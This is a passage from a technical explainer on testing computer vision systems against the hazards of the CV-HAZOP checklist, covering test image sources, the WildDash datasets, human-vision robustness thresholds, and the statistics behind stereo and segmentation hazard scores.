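With so many tests, some results will be misleading. If a model failed on 1% of images for every hazard, it would have about a 5% chance of passing each 300-image test, so it would pass about 14 of the 289 by luck. A much better model, which failed on 0.1% of images, would still have at least one failure in about 75 of the tests, so a rule that allows no failures would reject it. Larger samples with a small permitted number of failures distinguish good models from bad ones more reliably, but they cost more to collect.

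### Whether hazards act separately

The preference for images with a single hazard makes failures easier to explain, but it removes combinations such as low sun on a dirty windscreen. The 289 hazards form

289 × 288 / 2 = 41,616 pairs

and nearly 4 million groups of three. With 300 images per pair, the test set would need about 12.5 million images. Some pairs are impossible, such as complete darkness and direct sun, and many others probably do not interact. But someone has to decide which ones to leave out.

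Hazards also come in many degrees. Yuille and Liu describe a graphics program that draws a single object using 13 parameters, such as the camera's position, the lighting and the object's texture. With 1,000 values for each parameter, it could produce 10³⁹ different images, whereas a person sees roughly a billion images a year.

Combinatorial testing reduces the number by covering every pair of values without covering every full combination. Take three conditions with two values each. There are eight combinations, but four tests contain every possible pair:

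| Test | Sun | Windscreen | Coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | Clean | Dark |
| B | Low | Dirty | Pale |
| C | High | Clean | Pale |
| D | High | Dirty | Dark |

The savings grow quickly. Ten such conditions have 1,024 combinations, and six tests are enough to include all pairs.

Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch applied this approach to image data in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020). Their example is a pedestrian detector that has to work with different clothing, body sizes, times of day, junctions, backgrounds and weather. Because they consider testing every combination infeasible, they build a domain model, a structured description of the relevant conditions, and use it to generate a test set with guaranteed coverage of important features and their interactions. They also use the model to find out which data to collect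 next. They tried the method on an internal project and two public datasets.

The guarantee covers only combinations of the size the team has chosen. None of the four tests above combines low sun, a dirty windscreen and a dark coat. If the system misses the pedestrian only when all three occur together, every test passes. Covering every group of three conditions would detect this failure, but it requires more tests and might still miss a failure that needs four conditions.

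Each line of such a table also covers only one set of conditions, so the calculation for 300 images applies to every line. According to Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), a single robustness test already involves thousands of model runs, and existing testing frameworks cannot systematically explore and summarise results across combinations.

Yuille and Liu suggest looking for the worst case instead of sampling evenly. Testers would search for changes to a scene, such as an added obstacle or a different surface, that make the model fail but hardly affect a person's performance. This is a good way to find failures, but it doesn't give a failure rate because the search deliberately picks unusual images.

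### Whether test results predict operation

The checklist doesn't include the frequency or severity of each hazard, so every entry counts equally toward coverage. For example, a cracked lens counts as much as low sun.

Suppose a million encounters with pedestrians include 10,000 in low sun and 10 with a cracked lens. Model A misses 10% of pedestrians in low sun and 1% with a cracked lens. Model B misses 1% in low sun and 50% with a cracked lens. In operation, A would miss about 1,000 of these pedestrians and B about 105. Averaging the two checklist entries equally makes A look much better, with a miss rate of 5.5% against 25.5% for B.

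Risk ranking addresses this by giving more attention to hazards that are frequent or likely to cause serious harm. FMECA already does this for component failures. A team can also use risk ranking to decide how many images to collect. Suppose the team accepts one missed pedestrian per million encounters from each hazard. For a hazard that occurs in one encounter in 10,000, a failure rate of up to 1% is acceptable, so 300 images without a failure would be enough. For low sun, which occurs in one encounter in 100, the limit is 0.01%, so the team would need about 30,000 images without a failure.

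The frequencies are hard to find. Weather services record fog, but hardly anyone records how often a windscreen is dirty while the sun is low. Ceccarelli and Secci did not assign risk ratings to camera failures because they had no credible data. An estimate can also be wrong by a factor of ten, which changes the required number of images by the same factor. For rare hazards that could kill someone, it is safer to set a minimum number of tests than to drop them because their estimated frequency is low.

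Hazard frequencies also vary by location. A model that passes in a city with little fog may fail far more often on a foggy coast, even though its failure rate in fog is the same in both places.

Finally, a test set loses value when developers use it repeatedly. Suppose a model misses pedestrians in 12 fog images, and the developers add those images to the training data. The model may then pass because it has learned those images. The test set's coverage is still 100%, but the team needs new fog images to find out whether the model has improved.

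## Obtaining test images for a listed hazard

Testers can get images of a listed hazard by searching existing recordings, staging the hazard in front of a camera, rendering it with computer graphics, or altering an ordinary photograph. For example, row 502 describes a transparent object that the software does not recognise. The makers of a delivery robot that must not drive into glass doors could get images of this hazard by searching other robots' videos for glass doors, putting a pane of glass in a corridor, building a corridor with a glass door in a game engine, or trying to edit a glass door into a photograph.

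| Source | Realism | Control over the hazard | Cost | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | High | Low, because testers have to take what they find | Long searches and labelling by hand | People can outline objects, but distances need extra equipment |
| Staged | High for the hazard, often lower for the setting | High, for a few conditions at a time | Labour for each arrangement | Testers can measure it beforehand |
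| Rendered | Depends on how well the program imitates light and cameras | Very high | High for the first scene, low for each further image | Automatic |
| Altered | High for the scene, often lower for the hazard | High, for a small set of hazards | Very low | The original photograph's labels usually still apply |

### Recorded images

In 2018, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues used the checklist to build a new dataset, WildDash, rather than to check existing datasets. WildDash contains road scenes for testing semantic segmentation, in which software assigns a label such as "road" or "person" to every pixel.

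They first specialised CV-HAZOP for this task. They left out most hazards that involve time, because the software only gets a single frame, and merged the rest into ten groups:

- blur
- unusual road surfaces or coverings
- lens distortion
- a visible bonnet
- objects that hide each other
- overexposure
- underexposure
- particles in the air
- dirt, drops or reflections on the windscreen
- unusual vehicles and people

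These groups mostly describe effects, whereas CV-HAZOP classifies hazards by where they first occur. Zendel and colleagues made the change because recordings rarely contain enough examples of each separate entry, and because the cause of an effect often cannot be identified from a frame. For example, a blurred car may have moved during the exposure or been out of focus. However, a group can mix very different conditions. Light snowfall and thick fog both count as particles, and the scores for that group varied so much that the team planned to split it.

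The images came from dashcam videos on YouTube. Each video had to be filmed facing forwards and contain at least one hazard, with some frames before and after it. The team picked about 1,800 frames with particular hazards in mind, while also looking for a mixture of countries, roads and seasons. They rated each of the ten hazards in every frame as "none", "low" or "high". "High" meant that the hazard clearly affected large parts of the image or changed the appearance of people or vehicles. Under the second condition, a small patch of glare over a pedestrian can count as "high", whereas the minimum area in the 2017 stereo survey could have excluded it.

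The final selection had 70 public images and 141 test images with secret ground truth, plus 15 negative test cases. Keeping the ground truth secret makes it harder for developers to train on the test images. An impact score, calculated using the severity ratings, compares a model's results at different levels of a hazard.

In 2022, *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, by Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues, presented WildDash 2, a follow-up dataset of 5,032 frames taken from videos from more than 150 countries. The team searched specifically for difficult scenes, but some hazards remained rare. Objects severely hid each other in 41% of the frames, whereas only 1.9% (about 96 frames) had severe fog, rain or snow, and 0.1% (about five) had severe lens distortion. Rain is particularly hard to find in still images because often the drops in the air are invisible, or the water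 is on the windscreen and belongs to another hazard group.

The first WildDash made up for a lack of images with lens distortion by including a few artificially distorted frames. Zendel and colleagues didn't do this in WildDash 2 because they wanted only real images. They also left faces unblurred, since a network trained on blurred faces might learn to classify any blurred blob as a face. To comply with data protection rules, they gave access only to registered researchers.

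Using public videos also limits what ground truth is available. A person can outline a car in a video but cannot reliably measure how far away it was. That would require a measurement vehicle, and sending one to 150 countries would have been too expensive.

### Classifiers that look for hazards

Searching videos by hand is slow, so the WildDash 2 team trained ten neural networks to help. Each network rates one hazard as "none", "low" or "high". The team used 80% of the frames for training and the rest, about 1,060 per hazard, for testing.

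The table compares each network with a method that always gives the most common rating. The last column shows how many severe cases the network detected at all, meaning it rated them "low" or "high".

| Hazard | Accuracy | Accuracy of the trivial method | Severe cases noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 53% | 51% | 46 of 63 |
| Road surface | 80% | 74% | 84 of 108 |
| Lens distortion | 74% | 90% | No severe cases in the test |
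| Bonnet | 93% | 62% | 198 of 206 |
| Hidden objects | 57% | 44% | 430 of 468 |
| Overexposure | 91% | 85% | 63 of 90 |
| Particles | 80% | 93% | 22 of 23 |
| Windscreen | 75% | 63% | 47 of 49 |
| Underexposure | 78% | 86% | 67 of 68 |
| Unusual vehicles and people | 94% | 94% | 1 of 4 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to how useful these networks are. The network for unusual vehicles and people has the highest accuracy, but it missed three of the four severe cases and is hardly better than always answering "none". The network for particles is less accurate than always answering "none", yet it detected nearly every severe case. It flagged 247 frames, of which 66 contained particles. Someone using it would view about four flagged frames to find one with particles, compared with about 14 frames without the network.

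Zendel and colleagues estimate that the networks cut the search effort by a factor of about ten for six of the hazards, including hidden objects and overexposure. For hidden objects, this estimate can't be confirmed on the test frames, because 78% of the frames contain hidden objects, so even a perfect network could save little work. The saving could be larger in raw video, where most frames are unremarkable. However, they describe the networks as prototypes and consider 5,000 frames too few for reliable results on arbitrary driving images.

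Preselection can also bias a dataset. The overexposure network rated 27 of the 90 severely overexposed frames as "none". If a team collects only flagged frames, it will miss the kinds of overexposure that the network fails to detect, which may also be the hardest for other networks. Checking a random sample of the unflagged frames would show what is missing.

### Staged images

To stage row 502, the robot's makers could place a glass pane 1, 2 and 4 m from the camera, change the lamps on either side, and photograph the pane both clean and dusty. Measuring the distance with a tape gives them ground truth even where a laser scanner's beam would pass straight through the glass. The laboratory tests of the lidar entries used a glass carafe in a similar way.

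The work of staging test images depends mainly on how often someone has to rearrange the scene. Wu and Tsotsos took 2,240 photographs but needed only 35 combinations of object and light level, because the camera could go through its 64 settings by itself. Many camera hazards are therefore easy to stage. The makers of the robot, by contrast, would have to move the pane 2,240 times to photograph 35 kinds of glass at 64 distances.

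Some hazards are too large for a laboratory, but testers can reproduce a few of them at a smaller scale. Fog removes the same share of contrast over 2.5 m as over 25 m if it is ten times as dense. A 2.5 m fog chamber can therefore reproduce the contrast of a pedestrian 25 m away, but a real person in it would look ten times too tall. Testers would need a one-tenth-scale doll or a lens with a tenth of the focal length.

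Images of dolls and toys can differ from real scenes in ways unrelated to the hazard being tested. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier laboratory set-up with toys and a robotic arm, which gave good control but produced images very unlike those taken in normal conditions. WildDash includes a road scene made of toys among its negative test cases. If a model misses a toy car in artificial fog, the fog may not be the reason, so testers need clear-air images of the same toy as a control.

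### Rendered images

In a rendered corridor, the transparency of the glass door is a number, and testers can change it without changing anything else. Zhang and colleagues developed UnrealStereo for this purpose, a tool that uses the game engine Unreal Engine 4 to produce pairs of images for stereo vision. They made four virtual scenes with one hazard each:

- a television screen with adjustable gloss
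- a room whose walls and ceiling gradually lose their texture
- a sliding glass door with adjustable opacity
- bamboo, fences and plants, where the distance changes abruptly from one pixel to the next

They rendered every scene from ten viewpoints and increased the first three hazards step by step.

The program has the position of every surface, so it can calculate the ground truth, but the result sometimes needs correcting. Unreal Engine's own record of distances left out transparent objects, so the distance recorded at a glass door would have been the distance to the room behind it. Zhang and colleagues had to fix this, because otherwise an algorithm that missed the door would have been scored as correct.

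UnrealStereo also produces masks, which mark the pixels that a hazard affects. Someone labels the material of each object once, and the program then marks every glossy or transparent pixel in all the images. In real photographs, people have to outline these areas by hand in each image. The team bought six ready-made game scenes and rendered 10,825 image pairs from them. Such scenes cost less than $50, and some are free.

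To check whether the results apply to real images, Zhang and colleagues hand-marked glossy, textureless and transparent areas in KITTI, and glossy and textureless ones in Middlebury. The table shows the share of pixels where the disparity was wrong by more than 3 pixels. "Rendered gloss" refers to the television screen at high gloss.

| Algorithm | KITTI, all areas | Rendered gloss | Glossy areas in Middlebury | Glossy areas in KITTI |
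|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-CNN | 4.5% | 59.6% | 37.2% | 21.2% |
| CoR | 4.9% | 27.6% | 30.5% | 23.4% |
| SPS-St | 5.1% | 28.5% | 36.5% | 23.0% |
| ELAS | 9.3% | 64.5% | 57.9% | 35.9% |
| DispNetC | 10.7% | 81.5% | 82.4% | 36.8% |

MC-CNN had the best overall score but made more than twice as many errors as CoR on the rendered screen. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a good overall score does not guarantee good results on hazards, and say that the real photographs confirm this. The Middlebury photographs do confirm it for gloss, though by a smaller margin. But in KITTI's glossy areas, MC-CNN made the fewest errors of the five methods, possibly because the reflections there were milder than on the rendered screen. MC-CNN also used the settings from its KITTI competition entry, so it was better suited to those photographs than to the virtual room.

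The correlations between rendered and real results are also less convincing than they look. For average error, they range from 0.16 (textureless areas in KITTI) to 0.87 (textureless areas in Middlebury). With only five algorithms, unrelated scores would produce a correlation beyond ±0.88 about one time in 20, so even the highest of these values could be due to chance. The 0.16 rises to 0.54 if the rendered walls have a medium level of texturelessness instead of a high one. KITTI's blank surfaces may well resemble the medium level, but choosing the level after seeing the results makes the match look better than it is.

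Rendering is most useful for finding the point where an algorithm starts to fail. Testers can then photograph a few real scenes around that point. Zhang and colleagues recommend this approach because it needs far fewer hand-labelled photographs.

### Altered images

The easiest way to obtain test images is to alter photographs that already have labels. A program adds noise or blur, and the labels remain correct because nothing in the scene moves. Researchers often use ready-made collections such as ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, which contain altered photographs from the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 datasets, with five preset strengths for each alteration.

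Many standard alterations have a match in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, but they usually simplify the hazard.

| Alteration | Matching entries | What a simple version gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Rows 1156 and 1166 | Real photon noise varies with brightness |
| Defocus blur | Rows 1015–1019 | Real defocus depends on the distance of each object |
| Motion blur | Row 1121 | If only a car is moving, only the car should blur |
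| Higher brightness | Rows 125 and 1120 | A real lamp can also cause ghosts and blooming |
| Fog | Rows 240–242 and 254 | Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones |
| Compression | The camera's electronics | Very little, because the camera does the same calculation |

Better programs can correct some of these errors. A program that adds fog to an image needs the distance from the camera to whatever each pixel shows. KITTI supplies these distances for part of each image, but dashcam video does not include them.

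Filters cannot simulate other entries, because a filter calculates new pixels from the old ones and the photograph does not contain the necessary information. Turning a wall into a mirror (rows 478–479) would require information about what is behind the camera. Moving the sun (row 30) changes every shadow, and the shadows depend on sides of objects that the photograph does not show. Whether a flickering lamp looks dark (row 129) depends on when the camera took the picture.

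Hidden objects (rows 540–542 and 561) are a partial exception. A tester can paste a lamp post over a pedestrian, but this adds material from another picture, and the tester must also draw the post's shadow. For a stereo camera, the tester must also shift the post by the right disparity between the two images. Removing a real post to reveal the person behind it requires another photograph. An image generator could invent that person, but someone would then have to label and check the result like a new photograph.

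The robot's glass door fails for the same reason as the mirror. The pane would have to reflect the corridor behind the robot.

Simple alterations work well for negative test cases, where realism matters less. WildDash includes a street scene turned upside down, one with inverted colours and one with two colour channels swapped. An upside-down road is still a road, so Zendel and colleagues accept either the correct label or "invalid" for such areas.

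### From 954 entries to eight alterations

Someone still has to decide how much image alteration a model should withstand. The five levels in ImageNet-C are preset and not based on what a system needs. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases the limit on human vision.

They started with all 1,470 rows of CV-HAZOP and removed those that a change to a single image cannot represent. These were the entries about the algorithm, the number of observers and time. This left 954. (The coloured notes in the annotated copy of the checklist come from this work.)

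Next, Hu and colleagues took 50 image alterations from ImageNet-C and the software library Albumentations, and tried to match each one to a location, parameter and guide word. Defocus blur, for instance, matches "observer optomechanics / focusing / less" in row 1018. They matched 45 alterations, 31 of which could vary continuously in strength. Several alterations often matched the same entry, so they kept one per entry, which left eight.

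Two popular collections of image filters cover eight of the checklist's 954 entries, or less than 1%. The true coverage is somewhat higher because some entries overlap, including five on the effects of defocus, but it is still only a small part of the list. Most of the other entries need recorded, staged or rendered images.

### How much change a model must tolerate

The setting of a filter is a poor measure of its effect. Brightening a dark photograph may make a car easier to see, while the same setting can wipe it out in a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore measured the visual change in each image:

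Δv = 1 − VIF.

The visual information fidelity (VIF) formula estimates how much of the original image's visual information is left, with 1 meaning no loss. Δv is set to 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the image.

They then defined two requirements:

- **Correctness:** m(altered images with Δv ≤ t_c) ≥ m(original images)
- **Consistency:** s(altered images with Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ s(barely altered images)

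Here m is the model's accuracy, and s is the share of changed images for which it gives the same answer as for the original. The limits t_c and t_p are the largest changes that leave people's accuracy and answers, respectively, unaffected. The requirements mean that if a change does not affect people, it should not affect the model either. The second requirement needs no ground truth, because it only compares the model's answers with each other.

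A model can meet the first requirement and fail the second. Suppose it classifies 90 of 100 original photographs correctly. After the alteration, it gets 10 of those wrong but correctly classifies the 10 it had misclassified. Its accuracy is still 90%, so it meets the first requirement, but 20 of its answers have changed.

A model that answers "no car" to every image would meet both requirements perfectly, because altering the images changes neither its answers nor its accuracy. A test plan would therefore also need a minimum accuracy.

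To find the limits, Hu and colleagues showed photographs to about 2,000 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of noise, and participants had to choose between "car" and "not a car". The team used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images for each of the eight alterations. Five people judged every image, which gave 80,000 answers, and nobody saw more than one version of the same photograph. The team then sorted the images by Δv and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals.

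| Alteration | Limit for correctness (t_c) | Limit for consistency (t_p) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Colour shift (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

(The paper's text has slightly different limits for brightness, 0.80 and 0.86.)

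People could still recognise cars in images that had lost most of their visual information by this measure. But the limits apply only to similar photographs. When the team repeated the experiment with the tiny, blurry pictures of CIFAR-10, the limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61.

The limits also depend on the number of answers. If people are right about 95% of the originals and a group of altered images has 250 answers, a drop of about 2 percentage points is statistically significant. With 25 answers, the drop must be about 7 points. A smaller experiment would therefore detect the decline only when the images are more heavily altered, and the resulting higher limit makes the requirement stricter for the model.

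### Results for 13 models

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, six on ImageNet photographs and seven on CIFAR-10. None met the requirements with 95% confidence.

The network ResNet50 failed the test even though its accuracy in recognising cars fell by only 0.45 percentage points, from 99.53% on original photographs to 99.08% on noisy ones. It could pass only if the loss plus a margin for chance was zero or less. The margin was about 1 point, so ResNet50 would have needed an accuracy of more than 100% on the noisy images. A larger sample would reduce the margin, but even a model that lost no accuracy would usually fail by chance. It would be more practical to allow a small loss, such as half a point, and require the model to stay within it.

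The size of the losses is more informative. The ImageNet models lost between 0.1 and 0.5 points of accuracy, and the CIFAR-10 models between 0.8 and 8. Small losses can still matter if cars are rare in the test images. If 1% of the images showed a car, a model could miss a third of the cars and lose only a third of a point.

The new limits also changed the ranking of the models. A model called RLAT ranked first of seven on the compressed images in CIFAR-10-C, but fifth when the models were ranked by how much accuracy they lost within the human limits. Hu and colleagues attribute such differences to the benchmarks having too many weak alterations. For noise, defocus and frost, even the strongest alterations in ImageNet-C are well below the level at which people begin to have trouble.

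### Whether human vision is the right standard

Human vision can be too lenient a standard for some tasks. A camera that inspects turbine blades has to detect hairline cracks that people miss, and a stereo camera has to measure distances that people can only guess. In driving, low sun blinds people as well as cameras, so a limit based on human performance would allow a car to miss a pedestrian in the kind of glare that NHTSA is investigating.

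One reply is that the human limit is a minimum standard. Hu and colleagues propose it for systems that take over tasks from people. It suits driving in one respect, because road signs and brake lights are designed for human eyes. A car that misses a pedestrian any driver would have seen is hard to defend, whatever else it can do. Hu and colleagues also answer the opposite complaint, that the standard is too hard for current models. They say that training on a wider range of alterations might enable models to meet it, though they had not tested this.

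The human limit is a reasonable minimum for recognising cars. It should not be the only limit where a failure can injure someone, because how much warning a machine needs does not depend on how well people see. The fog specification for the car started from the car's stopping distance, and the delivery robot's makers could do the same. If the robot needs 1 m to stop, it has to detect the glass door from more than 1 m away, even in light in which people would walk into it.

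## Measuring how much a hazard degrades a model

To measure how much a hazard degrades a model, a tester compares the model's errors with and without the hazard. The difference reflects the hazard's effect only if little else has changed. For example, drops on a windscreen usually come with a dark sky and a wet road, so a model's extra errors in the rain may have nothing to do with the drops.

### Stereo errors in marked areas

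The first measurement for CV-HAZOP avoided much of this problem by comparing different parts of the same images. When the experts searched KITTI and two editions of Middlebury for hazards, they also roughly outlined each one they found, 236 in all. In 2015, Zendel and colleagues ran six stereo algorithms on the three datasets and counted a pixel as wrong if its disparity was off by more than 2 pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.5 m apart, a 2-pixel error changes an object's estimated distance from 20 m to 18.5 m or 21.7 m.

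They calculated the share of wrong pixels for four areas, which they call masks:

| Mask | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Shape | Everything inside the expert's outline |
| Box | A box with the same size and centre as the outline |
| Random | A box of the same size at a random place in the same image |
| All | The whole image, except a strip at the left edge |

The table below shows the error rate inside the outlines divided by the error rate for whole images. A ratio of 1.61 could mean that 16.1% of the pixels inside the outlines were wrong, compared with 10% overall.

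| Algorithm | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.17 |
| Census | 1.83 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| SGBM | 1.95 | 1.67 | 1.84 |
| Cost-volume filtering | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.29 |
| PatchMatch | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| SCAA | 1.15 | 1.97 | 1.05 |

All 18 ratios are above 1, from 1.05 to 2.23. The other two masks help to explain why. Random boxes had about the same error rates as whole images, so the ratios are not high simply because images with hazards are harder throughout or because small patches give different results from whole images. Boxes centred on the hazards had clearly higher error rates, so the position matters. In most cases the exact outlines had higher rates still, which suggests that the hazard causes the errors and not something next to it.

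The ratios probably understate the effect, because the whole image includes the marked area. Suppose hazards cover 10% of an image, and an algorithm gets 20% of those pixels wrong but only 10% of the others. The error rate for the whole image is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 10% = 11%, so the ratio is 1.8 even though the hazard doubled the error rate. The experts also marked only one example of each hazard per dataset, so the unmarked areas contain hazards too.

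However, the experiment counted a missing result as an error. Three of the algorithms (SAD, census and SGBM) deliberately leave out areas with too little texture, which is sensible for a blank wall. A robot can slow down if a distance is missing, but it will act on a false one. The ratios do not distinguish missing distances from false ones.

The highest and lowest ratios both come from KITTI, which is the weakest part of the evidence. Only 37% of the pixels inside its outlines had ground truth, compared with more than 90% in both Middlebury datasets, partly because some of the hazards had also disturbed KITTI's laser scanner. If an outline contains 1,000 pixels, 370 of them have ground truth, and 30% of those are wrong, there are 111 known errors. The other 630 pixels could all be right or all be wrong, so the true error rate could be from 11% to 74%. With ground truth for 920 pixels and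 the same 30% error rate among them, the range would be only 28% to 36%. The pixels that the scanner could measure were probably also easier for the cameras, so KITTI's ratios may be too low.

The experiment also had no control for the experts' own knowledge. People who know stereo vision might have marked equally difficult areas without a checklist. The ratios are good evidence that the marked areas are hard, but not that anyone needs CV-HAZOP to find them. Because the ratios combine all the hazards, they do not show which checklist entries matter most.

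### Significance tests for the stereo experiment

The longer 2017 version of the study added a test of whether these differences could be due to chance, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each image pair, it takes the difference between the error rates of two masks. It then ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and calculates

W = sum of the ranks of positive differences − sum of the ranks of negative ones

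z = W / √(N(N + 1)(2N + 1) / 6),

where N is the number of differences that are not zero. If z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, a difference this large would occur less than 5% of the time by chance.

Suppose the marked area has a higher error rate than the whole image in nine of ten images. If the exception has the third-smallest difference, W is 55 − 2 × 3 = 49 and z is 49 / 19.6 = 2.5, which is significant. If the exception has the largest difference, W is 35 and z is 1.8, which is not significant.

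For all the algorithms together, the outlines were significantly harder than the centred boxes, and both were significantly harder than the random boxes and the whole images. Random boxes and whole images did not differ significantly, even with 100 random boxes for every outline.

The results were clearest for older algorithms and those built for speed. SCAA, one of the newest, showed the same pattern, but its results were never statistically significant. Hazards may still affect it, since its ratio of 1.97 on Middlebury 2014 is the second highest in the table. Only 17 of that dataset's images contained marked hazards, so a few unusual images could easily have hidden the effect.

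### Whole images with hazards

In their 2017 survey of stereo datasets, Zendel and colleagues compared whole images instead of marked areas. They ran a new set of algorithms on Middlebury, KITTI, Sintel, HCI Training and Freiburg. (They give the number as nine in the abstract but name eight in the text.) One of the algorithms, MC-CNN, was a neural network trained on KITTI.

The images were sorted into five groups by the share of pixels with a disparity error of more than 4 pixels: under 5%, 5–10%, 10–20%, 20–50% and over 50%. In every dataset and for every algorithm, images chosen as examples of hazards were generally more likely than images overall to fall into the two hardest groups, and less likely to fall into the two easiest.

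The hazards alone may not explain this. The analysts gave 1/64 of the picture as an example of a large enough hazard. That is 1.6% of the pixels, so getting all of them wrong could not move an image from under 5% to over 20%. Images in the hardest groups must have had much larger hazards or other difficulties. Where no image showed a hazard on its own, the analysts had chosen the strongest example of it, which favours difficult images. The samples were also small. Sintel had 13 hazard images to divide among five groups.

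Another experiment used those 13 images to test how much data it takes to compare algorithms. Average scores on the hazard images separated the algorithms about as well as scores on 13 random images from Sintel. The hazard images had no clear advantage for ranking, but they give the tester a likely reason for each failure.

For future tests, Zendel and colleagues recommended marking the hazards within each image, because the rest of the picture can outweigh a small one.

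### The WildDash impact score

WildDash has many images for most of its hazard groups. For each group, WildDash calculates the model's average score on images with a severity of "none", "low" and "high". The impact of a hazard is

impact = min(low, high) / max(none, low) − 1.

If a model scores 50% on images without blur, 45% on slightly blurred ones and 35% on severely blurred ones, the impact is 35/50 − 1 = −30%. The "low" score appears twice because Zendel and colleagues regard these images as borderline cases, which may or may not affect a model. (The formula printed in their 2018 paper has "none" and "high" the wrong way round, but the results in the paper match the version above.)

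This formula is biased towards finding harm. The smaller of "low" and "high" cannot exceed "low", and the larger of "none" and "low" cannot be less than "low". The impact therefore cannot be positive, so WildDash's rule that positive impacts count as zero has no effect. The impact is zero only if the model does at least as well on "low" as on "none", and at least as well on "high" as on "low".

Two results from 2018 show the problem. The scores are mean intersection over union, which divides the area where the model's label and the correct label agree by the total area either covers, for each class, and then averages over the classes. For one hazard, the model scored 31.0 on unaffected images, 28.6 on slightly affected ones and 32.8 on severely affected ones. It scored highest on the severely affected images, yet the impact is 28.6/31.0 − 1 = −8%. For another hazard, the scores were 26.4,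 32.1 and 30.4. The model scored lowest on the unaffected images, yet the impact is −5%.

Chance alone can produce such values. If a hazard had no effect, with a true score of 50 at all three levels and a typical error of 3 points in each measured score, the impact would average about −6%. A simpler measure, high / none − 1, would largely avoid this bias. It also gives −30% for the blur example, but +6% and +15% for the two hazards from 2018.

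### The leaderboard

The current version, WildDash 2, scores panoptic segmentation, in which the software labels every pixel and also separates individual cars and people. The score is called panoptic quality (PQ):

PQ = average overlap of matched segments × matches / (matches + ½ × false segments + ½ × missed segments).

Overlap is again measured as intersection over union, and a predicted segment matches a real one if their overlap is more than 0.5. Suppose an image shows four cars. A model finds three of them, each with an overlap of 0.8, and predicts one car that does not exist. Its PQ for cars is 0.8 × 3 / (3 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.6, or 60%.

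The leaderboard on WildDash's website has three panoptic entries:

| | Seamseg, larger network | Seamseg, smaller network | EffPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PQ on ordinary test images** | 32.4% | 32.1% | 28.2% |
| **PQ on negative test cases** | 15.1% | 13.4% | 11.2% |
| Impact of blur | −21% | −19% | −9% |
| Road coverings | −23% | −18% | −9% |
| Lens distortion | 0% | 0% | −6% |
| Bonnet | −5% | −9% | −7% |
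| Hidden objects | −6% | −5% | −4% |
| Overexposure | −15% | −11% | −7% |
| Particles | −22% | −42% | −29% |
| Windscreen | −39% | −39% | −33% |
| Underexposure | −24% | −28% | −20% |
| Unusual vehicles and people | −13% | −12% | −18% |

The table on the website has no entry dates, but all three models are old. WildDash launched the beta version of this benchmark in June 2020. According to WildDash's *seamseg_rvcsubset* and *Baseline Panoptic submission Mapillary Vistas*, Oliver Zendel trained the first two models as baselines, using Seamless Scene Segmentation. That method dates from 2019. *Robust Vision Challenge 2020* (August 2020) describes EffPS as the winner of that competition's panoptic segmentation challenge.

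Dirt, drops and reflections on the windscreen have a large impact on all three models, and so do particles and underexposure. Most of the impacts under 10% could be due to the bias in the formula. Some of the large impacts are also imprecise. For example, the impact of particles is −22% for one Seamseg network and −42% for the other. In WildDash 2 as a whole, 1.9% of frames have severe particles. If the share is the same among the 632 ordinary test images, each figure depends on only about 12 severe cases.

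A hazard's impact on a model is the change in the model's score relative to its own score in good conditions. If model A falls from 40% to 28% in fog, its impact is −30%. If model B falls from 25% to 22.5%, its impact is only −10%, but model A still scores higher in fog. EffPS has the smallest impacts for six of the ten hazards, but also the lowest overall score. A buyer should therefore compare models' scores in the hazard as well as the impacts.

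### Significance of the WildDash 2 results

In 2022, Zendel and colleagues published impacts for two more models, with significance tests. They trained the first, mvd100, on Mapillary Vistas, a large collection of street scenes from around the world. They produced the second, mix150, by training mvd100 further on a mixture of Mapillary and WildDash 2 images.

They used the Mann–Whitney U test, which works for two separate groups of images, even if the groups differ in size. It compares every image in one group with every image in the other and counts how often the first has the higher score. With 500 unaffected images and 12 severely affected ones, there are 6,000 comparisons. If the hazard has no effect, the unaffected image should score higher in about 3,000 of them. If it scores higher in 4,500, the probability of a result at least this uneven when the hazard has no effect (the p-value)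 is about 0.003.

| Hazard | Impact, mvd100 | p | Impact, mix150 | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | −22.6% | 0.0028 | −15.5% | 0.0588 |
| Road coverings | −46.6% | 0.0002 | −21.0% | 0.0008 |
| Lens distortion | 0.0% | 0.0967 | 0.0% | 0.0914 |
| Bonnet | −8.8% | 0.0694 | −6.3% | 0.0191 |
| Hidden objects | −3.3% | 0.0202 | −2.6% | 0.1165 |
| Overexposure | −15.7% | 0.0060 | −6.7% | 0.0595 |
| Particles | −30.0% | 0.0007 | −14.8% | 0.0595 |
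| Windscreen | −28.7% | 0.0015 | −26.3% | 0.0028 |
| Underexposure | −28.4% | 0.0003 | −11.0% | 0.0057 |
| Unusual vehicles and people | −12.3% | 0.1502 | −6.1% | 0.1115 |

At the usual limit of 0.05, seven of the ten hazards have a significant effect on mvd100 and four on mix150. (The paper's text also counts the bonnet as significant for mvd100, although its p-value is 0.069.)

With ten tests at the 0.05 limit, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, if the tests are independent. Dividing the limit by the number of tests gives a stricter threshold of 0.005. Five hazards meet this threshold for mvd100: blur, road coverings, particles, the windscreen and underexposure. Only road coverings and the windscreen meet it for mix150.

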